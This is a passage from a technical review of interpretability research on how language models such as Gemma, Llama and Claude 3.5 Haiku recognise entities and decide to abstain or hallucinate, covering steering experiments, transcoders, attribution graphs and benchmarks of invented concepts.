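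Weight removal addresses the dose objection better than random controls do, because it adds nothing to the residual stream. The model abstained less when it couldn't write along d, so something about that direction normally contributes to abstention, though it may not be the unknown latent. The dictionary has many thousands of latents in about 2,300 dimensions, so many of them point partly along d, and the edit removes those parts too. Ferrando and colleagues also report no comparison with removing a random direction. Removing one dimension of 2,300 would probably do little on average, but this would have been easy to check.

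### Setting the latents to values they normally take

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the dose objection on the same two latents in the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They first reproduced the steering result on 400 questions about unknown entities. Then, on 400 new questions, they set the unknown latent to chosen values only at the last token of the name.

| Edit to the unknown latent | Position | Change in abstention (percentage points) |
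|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 400 | Name to end of prompt | +46.0 |
| Value that the steering reaches | Last token of name | +12.0 |
| Value near the top of its normal range | Last token of name | +1.5 |

The interval around the last figure runs from −1.2 to +4.2, so there may be no effect. The other two rows suggest that the position of the intervention matters as well as its size. Most of the published effect seems to depend on intervening at the tokens after the name, where the model is about to begin its reply and there is no name to recognise.

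Raising the latent to a high normal value may change little because the latent is already on for many unknown names. Che and Li therefore also paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones, and swapped the latents' values within each pair. Before the swaps, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. If a latent accounted for this whole difference, giving a known name the value from its unknown partner would close the gap. The swaps shifted abstention by 5% to 20% of the gap, and none of the effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few pairs, 20% of the gap is only eight questions, so the test can't rule out modest effects.

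The model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the entire residual stream from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. This is evidence against a strong version of the attention explanation, in which the known latent controls whether the model retrieves what it has stored. Turning the latent up can raise attention, but its ordinary variation between two names for the same entity made no measurable difference to the answers.

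Che and Li repeated the swaps with a direction computed, like Brzezinka's, from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, giving unknown names the value from known ones removed 61% of the abstention gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value from unknown ones reproduced 89% of the gap. So familiarity does seem to influence abstention, but a single SAE latent seems to capture only a small part of the information the models use.

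### Boosting features in English and Arabic

Nearly all the work on recognition features uses one language at a time. In the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Al-Qurashi compared English with Arabic, using transcoders on the base model. A base model does not abstain by default, so the experiments measure only which guess the model makes.

Al-Qurashi found 4,697 features that were active on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin, then switched them on in the Batkin sentence at several strengths. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 8.7% at single strength and to 12.5% at double strength, where it became the top prediction. At five times strength it fell to 1.6% and the top prediction was "course", so the useful range is narrow here too.

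Al-Qurashi concludes that entity-recognition features are sufficient to induce hallucination. But the unedited model was already guessing golf, so the boost changed one unsupported guess into another. The features also weren't general signs of familiarity. Al-Qurashi selected them because they were active for Jordan, so they probably include features for basketball itself. Yona and colleagues found that activating a single entity's neuron at a placeholder word helped the model retrieve facts about that entity. A similar effect would explain the rise in "basketball" without any recognition signal.

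The closest the post comes to finding general recognition features is a group of 106 that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. They lie mostly in layers 4 to 10. They respond to the three names in English, but the post doesn't show that they are shared between languages. Ablating them lowered the prediction by 1.8%, while ablating 535 random features lowered it by 7.0% on average. Al-Qurashi takes this to mean that they aren't the circuit. But the control removed five times as many features, so the effect per feature was about the same. Ablating all 4,697 Jordan features did no more damage than ablating 4,697 random ones.

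In Arabic, the Jordan features at single strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but at double strength they cut it to 5.2%. This result is ambiguous because the Arabic names for basketball and football both begin with that word. The Arabic prompt also changed the fictional player's name to Muhammad Batkin, so the comparison with Michael Jordan changed both the first name and the surname.

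The most striking claim is that boosting works even when the model's stored fact is wrong, which would make sense because nothing in the network checks an attribute against the world. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai with a probability of 31.9%. Moving the tower's features onto an invented tower raised "Dubai" from 2.8% to 6.8%, and to 7.5% at double strength, although it never became the top prediction. But the Arabic for "tower" is *burj*, as in Dubai's Burj Khalifa, so that word may have prompted "Dubai" without the model having stored a false fact about the Eiffel Tower. Because it boosted only three entities and has these confounds, the post is a reasonable pilot study but weak evidence about how recognition works across languages.

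### What the asymmetry suggests about the wiring

Two mechanisms could make a model abstain on unfamiliar names. The model might answer by default and abstain when an "unknown" signal is present, or abstain by default and answer when a "known" signal is present. Both can produce the same behaviour on ordinary questions, but they should give different results when researchers turn the signals up or remove them.

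| Intervention | If "unknown" switches abstention on | If "known" switches abstention off | Result in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up the unknown latent | More abstention | Little change | Nearly total abstention |
| Turn up the known latent on unknown names | Little change | Much less abstention | Slightly less abstention |
| Remove the unknown direction | Less abstention | Little change | Much less abstention |
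| Remove the known direction | Little change | Abstention on known names | No published result |

Ferrando and colleagues' three results all fit the arrangement in which an "unknown" signal switches abstention on. Lindsey and colleagues describe a different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where abstention is on by default and a "known" signal switches it off. Two companies' models need not work the same way, so both accounts could be right.

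The evidence for Gemma is weaker than it looks in the table. The first two results come from very large interventions, and Che and Li's swaps at normal values don't show the same asymmetry. Their largest effect, the 20%, came from setting the known latent on unknown names to the value it has on known names, an intervention that did very little in the original experiment. The estimate is too noisy to support the opposite conclusion, but the asymmetry may result from the size of the original interventions rather than from how the model normally works.

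Brzezinka found that a push towards "familiar" abolished abstention in Gemma 4, but this result can't settle the matter either. The direction was computed as known minus unknown, so moving along it adds whatever marks a name as familiar and also subtracts whatever marks it as unfamiliar. Both arrangements therefore predict the same outcome.

Llama shows a more consistent asymmetry. Its known latent did not lower abstention in the original study. In Che and Li's swaps, making a known name look unfamiliar reproduced most of the abstention gap, but making an unknown name look familiar removed only 7% of it. Perhaps an unfamiliar name triggers abstention through several components, and correcting one direction at one token leaves the others active. Removing the unknown direction from all the weights did lower abstention, which is consistent with this explanation because that edit acts on every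 layer and token at once.

The most informative missing experiment is in the last row of the table. Ferrando and colleagues removed only the unknown direction from the weights. If removing the known direction in the same way made the model decline questions about Michael Jordan, that would be good evidence that abstention in Gemma is partly a default that recognition has to switch off.

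## The "can't answer" pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku and what suppresses it

Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that is missing for Gemma. They turned down the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to mark a question as answerable, then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Ferrando and colleagues had started from latents and steered them to see what they did. Lindsey and colleagues instead decided what to change by tracing a reply back through the network and mapping the features that had produced it. The map's reliability depends on the tracing method.

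### Transcoders

SAEs make it hard to trace how one feature leads to another. Suppose one SAE has a latent for Michael Jordan just before an MLP, and another has a latent for basketball just after it. Any influence of the Jordan latent on the basketball latent passes through thousands of non-linear neurons, so the size of that influence depends on everything else in the residual stream.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It takes the vector that goes into the MLP, activates a few features, and uses them to predict the vector that comes out. Researchers can then read from the weights how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports a blind case study in which researchers examined one feature's connections without looking at the text that activated it. They worked out that it responded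 to a semicolon after a surname and a year, as in a list of citations.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The cross-layer design helps because models often strengthen the same information in many consecutive layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all of those steps with one feature, instead of the separate feature for each step that an ordinary transcoder needs.

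About 235 features in Haiku's transcoder are active at an average token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it fails to capture roughly a fifth of what the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data, which matters here because abstention is mainly something chat models do.

### Attribution graphs

Errors build up if the transcoder replaces the MLPs outright. In a small 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work on one prompt at a time and add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at each layer and position, so the final logits match the real model's exactly. These corrections, called error nodes, can influence later features, but the method can't show what they represent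 or what produced them.

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream, at the values they had on that prompt. After that, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t becomes a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a weight that stays fixed for that prompt. The weight is the sum of the contributions from every path between the directions that s writes and the direction that t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The source excites the target when the product a(s)·w(s→t) is positive and inhibits it when the product is negative. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

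A small example with invented numbers shows why the attention has to be frozen. Suppose a feature for a known person has an activation of 2 at "Jordan" and writes along (2, 1). A head at the end of the prompt gives "Jordan" an attention weight of 0.6 and swaps the two numbers as it copies them. Each unit of activation then contributes 0.6 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 1.2). If a feature at the end of the prompt reads along (−1, −2), the weight between the two features is −0.6 − 2.4 = −3, and the edge is 2 × −3 = −6. This calculation requires the attention weight to stay at 0.6, but in the real model, changing the residual stream at "Jordan" can also change that weight.

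The resulting attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. They take the sizes of the edges, ignore their signs, and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence is

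M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M gives the direct effects, M² gives the effects along paths through one intermediate node, and higher powers cover longer paths. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. Researchers then read through the remaining graph and group features with similar roles by hand. The "can't answer", "unknown name" and "known answer" features in Haiku are groups of this kind.

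### Why Haiku apologises about Michael Batkin

When a user asked Haiku in a chat to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised. Lindsey and colleagues traced that reply from its first token, "I". Fine-tuning taught Haiku to open refusals with "I apologize", so this token is a reasonable sign that the model is about to decline. The same token could also begin a refusal of a harmful request, but this question is harmless.

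In one pathway in the graph, features related to sport feed into others that promote the names of sports, which favours an answer. A parallel pathway, centred on the "can't answer" features, favours the apology. These features cover slightly more than abstention, since in sample texts they are active both when the assistant says it lacks the information to respond and when it corrects or questions a user's assumption.

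The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on Human/Assistant conversations in general. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that abstention is the default in a chat, because the chat format alone promotes it, whatever the user asks. They infer this from the connections in a few graphs, not from how often the features are active across many chats. The claim could still hold if the "can't answer" features were inactive in most conversations, since other features can suppress them.

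The "unknown name" features supply further input. They are activated by the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a general feature for first names, so the model seems to treat any name as unfamiliar by default. In sample texts, these features fire consistently on surnames, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "unknown name" features because of their place in the circuit. The unknown latent in Gemma was labeled for the names it fires on, so the two labels are based on different evidence, even if the features do the same job.

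### What changes for Michael Jordan

Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. An attribution graph traced from that word would not explain why the model didn't apologise, because inactive features don't appear in these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took the "can't answer" features they had found using the Batkin prompt and traced those features' inputs on the Jordan prompt.

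On the Michael Jordan prompt, both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were at 10% or less of their levels on the Batkin prompt. Features specific to Michael Jordan inhibited the "can't answer" features directly. So did the "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when a user asks about people or things the model probably has information about. The Jordan features also excite these "known" features, so they suppress the apology both directly and indirectly. The "known answer" group was still active on the Batkin prompt, at 28% of its Jordan level, so its response to the two names differs in degree.

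Two pathways also support the answer itself, one from the Jordan features to basketball and the other from the word "sport" to sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues found the same arrangement in their 18-layer model with the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly affected the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. For Batkin, only the general pathway is available, which would explain why the model still guesses a sport.

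### The circuit as a sum

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chat layout always adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 3, and the "known answer" features subtract 6 when active. The "can't answer" feature is inactive unless its total input exceeds 2. Each unit of its activation adds 1 to the logit of "I", the first word of the apology. The logit of the best answer is 8 if the model has the fact and 3 if it can only guess a sport.

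| Prompt | Chat layout | Unknown name | Known answer | Total input | Logit of "I" | Logit of best answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +4 | +3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | Apology |
| Jordan | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 8 | Basketball |
| Batkin, with "known answer" switched on | +4 | +3 | −6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Guessed sport |

For Batkin, the apology's logit is 4 higher than the guess's, which makes the apology e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. In the last row, the total falls below the threshold and the guess becomes more likely than the apology, although no sport's logit has risen. The "known answer" features in this sum contain no information about which sport anyone plays. They only stop the model from declining to answer, and it then gives whichever answer the other pathway favours.

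The real circuit is more complicated. For example, the "known answer" features also inhibit the "unknown name" features, and each group contains several features with different weights.

### Testing the circuit

If this account is right, switching on the "known answer" features should make Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, and suppressing them should stop it from answering about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of each of the three feature groups on each prompt. The strengths below are multiples of the features' baseline activations, and the last column gives Haiku's main predictions for the first token of its reply.

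| Prompt | Group changed | Strength | Start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | Chess 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
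| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | 91% on an opening that leads to words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | Basketball 99% |

Boosting the "known answer" features made the model favor a guess over an apology on the Batkin prompt. Before the boost, "I", which begins the apology, was about 10,000 times as likely as the guess, "Chess", a logit gap of about 9. Afterwards, "Chess" was nearly six times as likely as "I", a gap of almost 2 in the other direction, for a total shift of about 11 logits. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups both fell to about a third of their original levels or less.

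Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports that Haiku then names as seemingly random. But chess was the top prediction in all three Batkin experiments, and it was already the most likely sport before any intervention, with a probability of 0.01%. The interventions seem to have revealed an existing guess. This fits the idea that the two pathways run in parallel and that the one producing the apology normally outweighs the one producing the guess.

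The results for Jordan are weaker. Turning up the "can't answer" features twentyfold made an apology the most likely reply, but "Basketball" still had a probability of 34%. Suppressing the "known answer" features stopped Haiku from answering, but it gave replies such as "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" and "Playoffs" instead of an ordinary apology. The first two suggest uncertainty, and the request for a one-word answer may explain their odd form. "Playoffs" looks more like a disrupted answer about basketball.

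Some of the changes that interventions cause inside the network are weaker evidence than they look. Ameisen and colleagues alter a feature, hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally after that. Within the held layers, any feature that the altered one feeds directly has to change roughly as the graph predicts, because the graph and the intervention use the same weights. A fall in the "can't answer" features when the "known answer" features rise may therefore confirm very little. The change in the reply is better evidence because it depends on the later layers, which run normally.

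### The predictions that failed

The last row of the table shows the clearest failure. According to the proposed circuit, "unknown name" features excite "can't answer" features, so turning up the "unknown name" features should make Haiku more likely to abstain on Jordan. In the invented sum, a fivefold increase would be enough, bringing the total to 4 + 15 − 6 = 13, well above the 8 for basketball. In Haiku, a twentyfold increase left "Basketball" at 99%, and Lindsey and colleagues could not produce an abstention with these features before the model's output broke down.

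The prediction seems to have failed because the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt when the "unknown name" features were turned up. The extra signal apparently never reached them, or other features cancelled it. The "known answer" features were still fully active, at 106% of their normal level, and may have been strong enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. The connection from "unknown name" to "can't answer" features may also be weaker than it appears in the graph, or may depend on features the transcoder missed.

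In the opposite experiment on Batkin, pushing the "unknown name" features to −20 cut the "can't answer" group to 7% and nearly eliminated the apology. We can't tell from this whether the default push from the chat layout is enough to make the model abstain by itself, because a push of −20 subtracts far more than the features were contributing. In the invented sum, the total would become 4 − 60 = −56, and the "can't answer" feature would turn off even though the chat layout's 4 alone would have kept it on. Setting the "unknown name" features to zero would be a better test of whether the default is sufficient.

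All of the changes that worked needed strengths well beyond the features' usual range. The dose objection to the Gemma experiments therefore applies here too, and changing random features by the same amount for comparison would make the results easier to judge. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If ten features produce an effect together and the researchers have found four, they have to push those four very hard to make up for the other six. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that the features and connections they found are only part of this circuit.

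Haiku's results are nearly the reverse of those from Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown latent had the larger effect. In Haiku, boosting the "known answer" features removed most abstention on an unknown name, while boosting the "unknown name" features had no effect on a known one. Both results fit a mechanism in which a "known" signal switches abstention off. The result of suppressing the "known answer" features roughly fits too, because the model stopped giving the right answer. The effect of the −20 push on Batkin fits less well, because removing an "unknown" signal should make little difference under that mechanism.

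### Other reasons for saying "I don't know"

Besides unfamiliar names, an assigned persona can make Haiku say it doesn't know an answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a short preliminary study in which a system prompt told Haiku that it was a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, the model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no such instruction or was told it was a graduate student.

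In the attribution graph, features for preschool children fed into features for speaking in the role of a child, which raised the activation of "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also influenced this pathway. It was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the model answered while playing a preschooler. Increasing this feature's activation on the easier question made the model more likely to decline to answer.

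The study examined one graph and doesn't establish that these features are the same as those in the "can't answer" group in the Batkin prompt. If they are the same or overlap, the pathway's activity doesn't reliably indicate missing knowledge. In this example, the model could answer the question but declined because of the role it was playing.

### What the graphs leave out

The evidence for this circuit comes from very few prompts. Besides the prompts about Batkin and Jordan, Lindsey and colleagues traced questions about papers by Andrej Karpathy and Josh Batson, and found several of the same features. This is some evidence that the features aren't specific to sport. But the percentages in the table are probabilities for single prompts. They don't show how often Haiku abstains on unknown names in general, or how often this circuit is the reason. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases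 as proof that the mechanism exists in particular examples, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graph omits inactive features, even those whose suppression is key to a reply. Ameisen and colleagues use this circuit to illustrate the problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt only because they had a matching prompt on which those features were active. The method is attractive mainly because it can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed, but this part of the search required a guess first. The search could easily miss a third group of features that suppresses abstention if that group were equally active for Batkin and Jordan.

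Freezing attention may hide even more, because the graph doesn't explain why attention heads move certain information from the name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma and Llama, turning up a recognition latent changed how much some heads attended to the name. The graph wouldn't show a similar effect in Haiku, and neither would the method's interventions, which keep the attention patterns from the original run. This could be one reason why turning up the "unknown name" features had so little effect on the Jordan prompt, although no experiment has tested that.

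Error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. The researchers also list obscure entities among the cases where their method tends to fail, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them. This is a problem for a study of unfamiliar names, though "Michael Batkin" may be an easier case than most, since it begins with a very common first name and the relevant features respond to names in general.

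A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs through a different mechanism from the one the model uses. Anthropic has built toy examples of this with a network that only computes the absolute value of a number. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, in a small logical model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but did not show the steps the model actually took, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. There is also preliminary evidence that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders can suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

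The claim that the "can't answer" features are active by default depends on a direct connection to them from the chat-layout features. If the transcoder has collapsed a longer chain into that connection, the content of the question may already play a part at the intermediate steps. The layout would still influence abstention, but "active by default on any chat prompt" would be too simple a description. Tracing the same prompts with an ordinary transcoder would help check for such steps.

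Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their approach predicts the effects of changes in the 18-layer model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match got considerably worse over later layers. They also warn that labels such as "unknown entity" probably lump together features with more specialised roles. They could check every feature involved in two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible sums, a check with no equivalent for names, and they still mislabelled many of those features at first.

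### Tracing attention, and the search for the circuit in other models

Later work has dealt with part of the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain an attention score in terms of pairs of features. If one writes the residual streams at the attending position and the attended one as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

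score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

The aᵢ are the activations of features at the attending position, the bⱼ are those at the other position, the v's are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A large positive term means that its pair of features increases the head's attention to the other position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so one can see which heads carried a piece of information and why they attended to its source.

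In their examples, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" fed both answers through different attention heads. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Steering the colour features these heads use was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The earlier kind of graph would show an edge from "banana" to the answer in each case but leave out the comparison that decided it. If Haiku similarly compares a question with what it has stored about a person, the Batkin and Jordan graphs would leave that out too.

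The method has its own limits. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions, so explaining why it attended to one position may require knowing why it ignored the others. Kamath and colleagues can't yet find the important inhibitory effects automatically. They also use SAEs instead of transcoders, so influences that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear. Their case studies cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions, but not the "can't answer" pathway. Applying the method to the Jordan example would show whether the "known answer" features affect attention to his name.

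It is also unclear whether models other than Haiku have this circuit. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a review of circuit tracing with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. It reports that several teams had rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, activates features for Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Other examples include antonyms in Gemma, ambiguous sentences in a small Llama model, and number comparison in GPT-2. The review does not include the "can't answer" circuit among these examples, and it lists how to find important suppressive connections as an open question.

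That absence is weak evidence against the circuit. The review's examples are mostly sentences for the model to complete, without a chat layout, and Haiku guessed when Lindsey and colleagues removed the layout. Al-Qurashi's experiments with the names Batkin and Jordan in Gemma also used a base model. A fair replication would need an open chat model that abstains on some names and a transcoder trained partly on conversations, since one trained only on ordinary text might never learn "can't answer" features.

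## How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues made Haiku invent a sport for Michael Batkin by boosting the model's "known answer" features. The misfire hypothesis is that a familiar name can activate those features by itself in an ordinary conversation. The model recognises the name, and this recognition suppresses abstention even if the model lacks the fact the user wants, so it gives the most plausible completion it can.

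### The Karpathy and Batson prompts

Lindsey and colleagues traced one natural example, in which Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" but declined to name a paper by Josh Batson.

The circuit behind the Batson reply looks much like the one for Batkin and includes two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan prompt were active. Switching them on weakened the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made Haiku hallucinate. The effect grew with the size of the boost.

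On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and strong enough suppression made Haiku abstain.

Weak activity in the "known answer" features can't be the whole explanation, because those features were also weakly active for Batkin, and Haiku still abstained. The reply depends on the balance between the groups, and the invented sum for Batkin and Jordan shows how similar "known answer" activity could lead to different replies. Suppose the "known answer" features are at half strength and subtract 3 instead of 6 from the chat layout's 4. For a familiar name like Karpathy's, the total is 1, which is below the threshold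 of 2, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name adds 3, which brings the total to 4, and the apology beats a guess with a logit of 3.

In the last step, Haiku chooses an answer. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, and the paper it named is one of the most famous in that field. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) describes a similar tendency in wrong answers to other questions. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director.

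Lindsey and colleagues infer from Haiku's wrong answer that it didn't know the right one. However, Haiku may have learned the title of a paper Karpathy did co-author, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", and confused it with a more famous one. Asking for his papers many times, in different words, would help settle this. The two prompts also differ in more than familiarity. Karpathy's link to deep learning makes one guess obvious, and Haiku may have had no equally strong candidate for Batson. The Batson intervention shows that boosting the "known answer" features can be enough to produce an invented answer, though the objection about unusually strong pushes may apply here too.

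### Recognising a person and knowing a fact

The hypothesis depends on a model recognizing an entity without knowing the particular fact the user asks about. A model that recognizes Michael Jordan's name will probably also know his sport, because almost any text that makes his name familiar also mentions basketball. But most people's publications get much less coverage than their names.

The label "known answer" suggests that some of Haiku's features track whether the model knows the requested fact. Such a feature should be active when a user asks about Jordan's sport and inactive when the user asks about his blood type, whereas a pure "known entity" feature should be equally active whatever the question. In "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy", the word "paper" comes before the name, so a feature active at the name could depend on what the user is asking for.

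The "known answer" features were active on a question that Haiku got wrong, so they don't reliably track whether Haiku knows the answer. They were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, which might mean that they partly track this, or only that Haiku had read less about Karpathy. A question about an obscure detail of Jordan's life would distinguish these explanations, but Lindsey and colleagues report no such test. It therefore isn't clear that these features carry any information that the "known entity" features don't.

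Ferrando and colleagues searched for a signal about the whole question. They collected questions that chat models had answered, left out the abstentions, and read the residual stream just before the reply. They then gave each SAE latent a t-statistic:

t = (mean activation on right answers − mean activation on wrong answers) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers in them. A latent scores highly if its average activation differs a lot between right and wrong answers compared with the variation within each group. As before, they chose the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

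In the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, the chosen latent separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. It may still be partly a signal about the entity, since wrong answers were probably more often about obscure names. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same film or city would remove that problem.

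*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives one reason a signal for the specific fact may be hard to find. Barack Obama's name appears with Chicago so often that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace, using much the same process that produces correct answers. To identify such errors in Llama 3 8B, the study blocked attention to the subject's name. It counted a wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject if blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer. About 16% of the wrong answers met this test, and the internal activity behind them closely resembled that behind right answers.

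The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many right answers must fall below their own average too. But errors driven by an association made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 29% for the most-viewed, which fits the hypothesis. These errors were also harder to train away. After training to abstain, the model declined only 33% of the questions that had led to them, compared with 82% of the questions that had led to other errors.

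### What the hypothesis predicts

Let a be the chance that a model answers when it lacks the requested fact, and k the chance that it has the fact. Then the share of all questions that get an invented answer is

invented = a × (1 − k)

If the hypothesis is right, a rises as names become more familiar, because recognition suppresses abstention. Knowledge also rises with familiarity, so 1 − k falls. These invented numbers show the result:

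| Name | Answers when the fact is missing | Fact is missing | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Middling | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Famous | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Invention peaks at moderate familiarity here because the model learns to recognise names before it learns most of the facts about them. In general, the rate of invention rises with familiarity as long as a grows proportionally faster than 1 − k shrinks. There is no peak if the model learns the facts as early as it learns to recognise the names. A model that never abstains also has no peak, because its a is always 1 and the rate falls as its knowledge grows.

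A more direct prediction is that *a* itself rises with familiarity. Testing this requires looking only at questions whose answers the model lacks, which are hard to identify for famous names because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

### Invented, rare and common concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026) ran the largest test of unfamiliar concepts with *PhantomBench*, a benchmark of about 62,400 invented ones. They made names by attaching a phrase from one real name to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner", and technical terms by swapping in other words or blends of words, as in "entermolecule chemistry". They then dropped anything that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. For comparison, they chose real concepts that were either rare (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) or common (at least 500).

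The questions asked whether a concept exists, what it means, and when or where it arose. Any reply that treated an invented concept as real counted as a hallucination. Averaged over six open chat models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

Many of the models abstained often on invented concepts and seldom on common ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but the most cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question and concept type, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates on rare concepts (0.755) than with rates on common ones (0.322). This doesn't show that models abstained equally often on rare and invented concepts, because the correlation would be the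 same if the rates on rare concepts were 20 points lower in every setting.

Jung and Gonen couldn't have found the predicted peak with this comparison. They recorded whether models answered questions about real concepts, but not whether the answers were right. Their groups also leave out phrases that appear between 15 and 500 times, and a phrase that appears 15 times in 2 trillion tokens is closer to unfamiliar than to moderately familiar.

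Some abstentions suggest that models respond to the particular fact as well as the name. When models abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept exists but declined to give the requested detail, for instance by saying it has no release date. Many of these replies may be reasonable corrections of an odd question, so they are weak evidence that the models checked what they knew.

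### When the name stays the same

In the benchmark, abstention can also vary greatly between questions about the same names. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted only 4.7% of the invented names as real when asked directly, but gave a date for 56.2% of them and a place for 80.4%. The existence question is easy to answer with "no", but the difference between dates and places is harder to explain if name recognition determines whether the model abstains.

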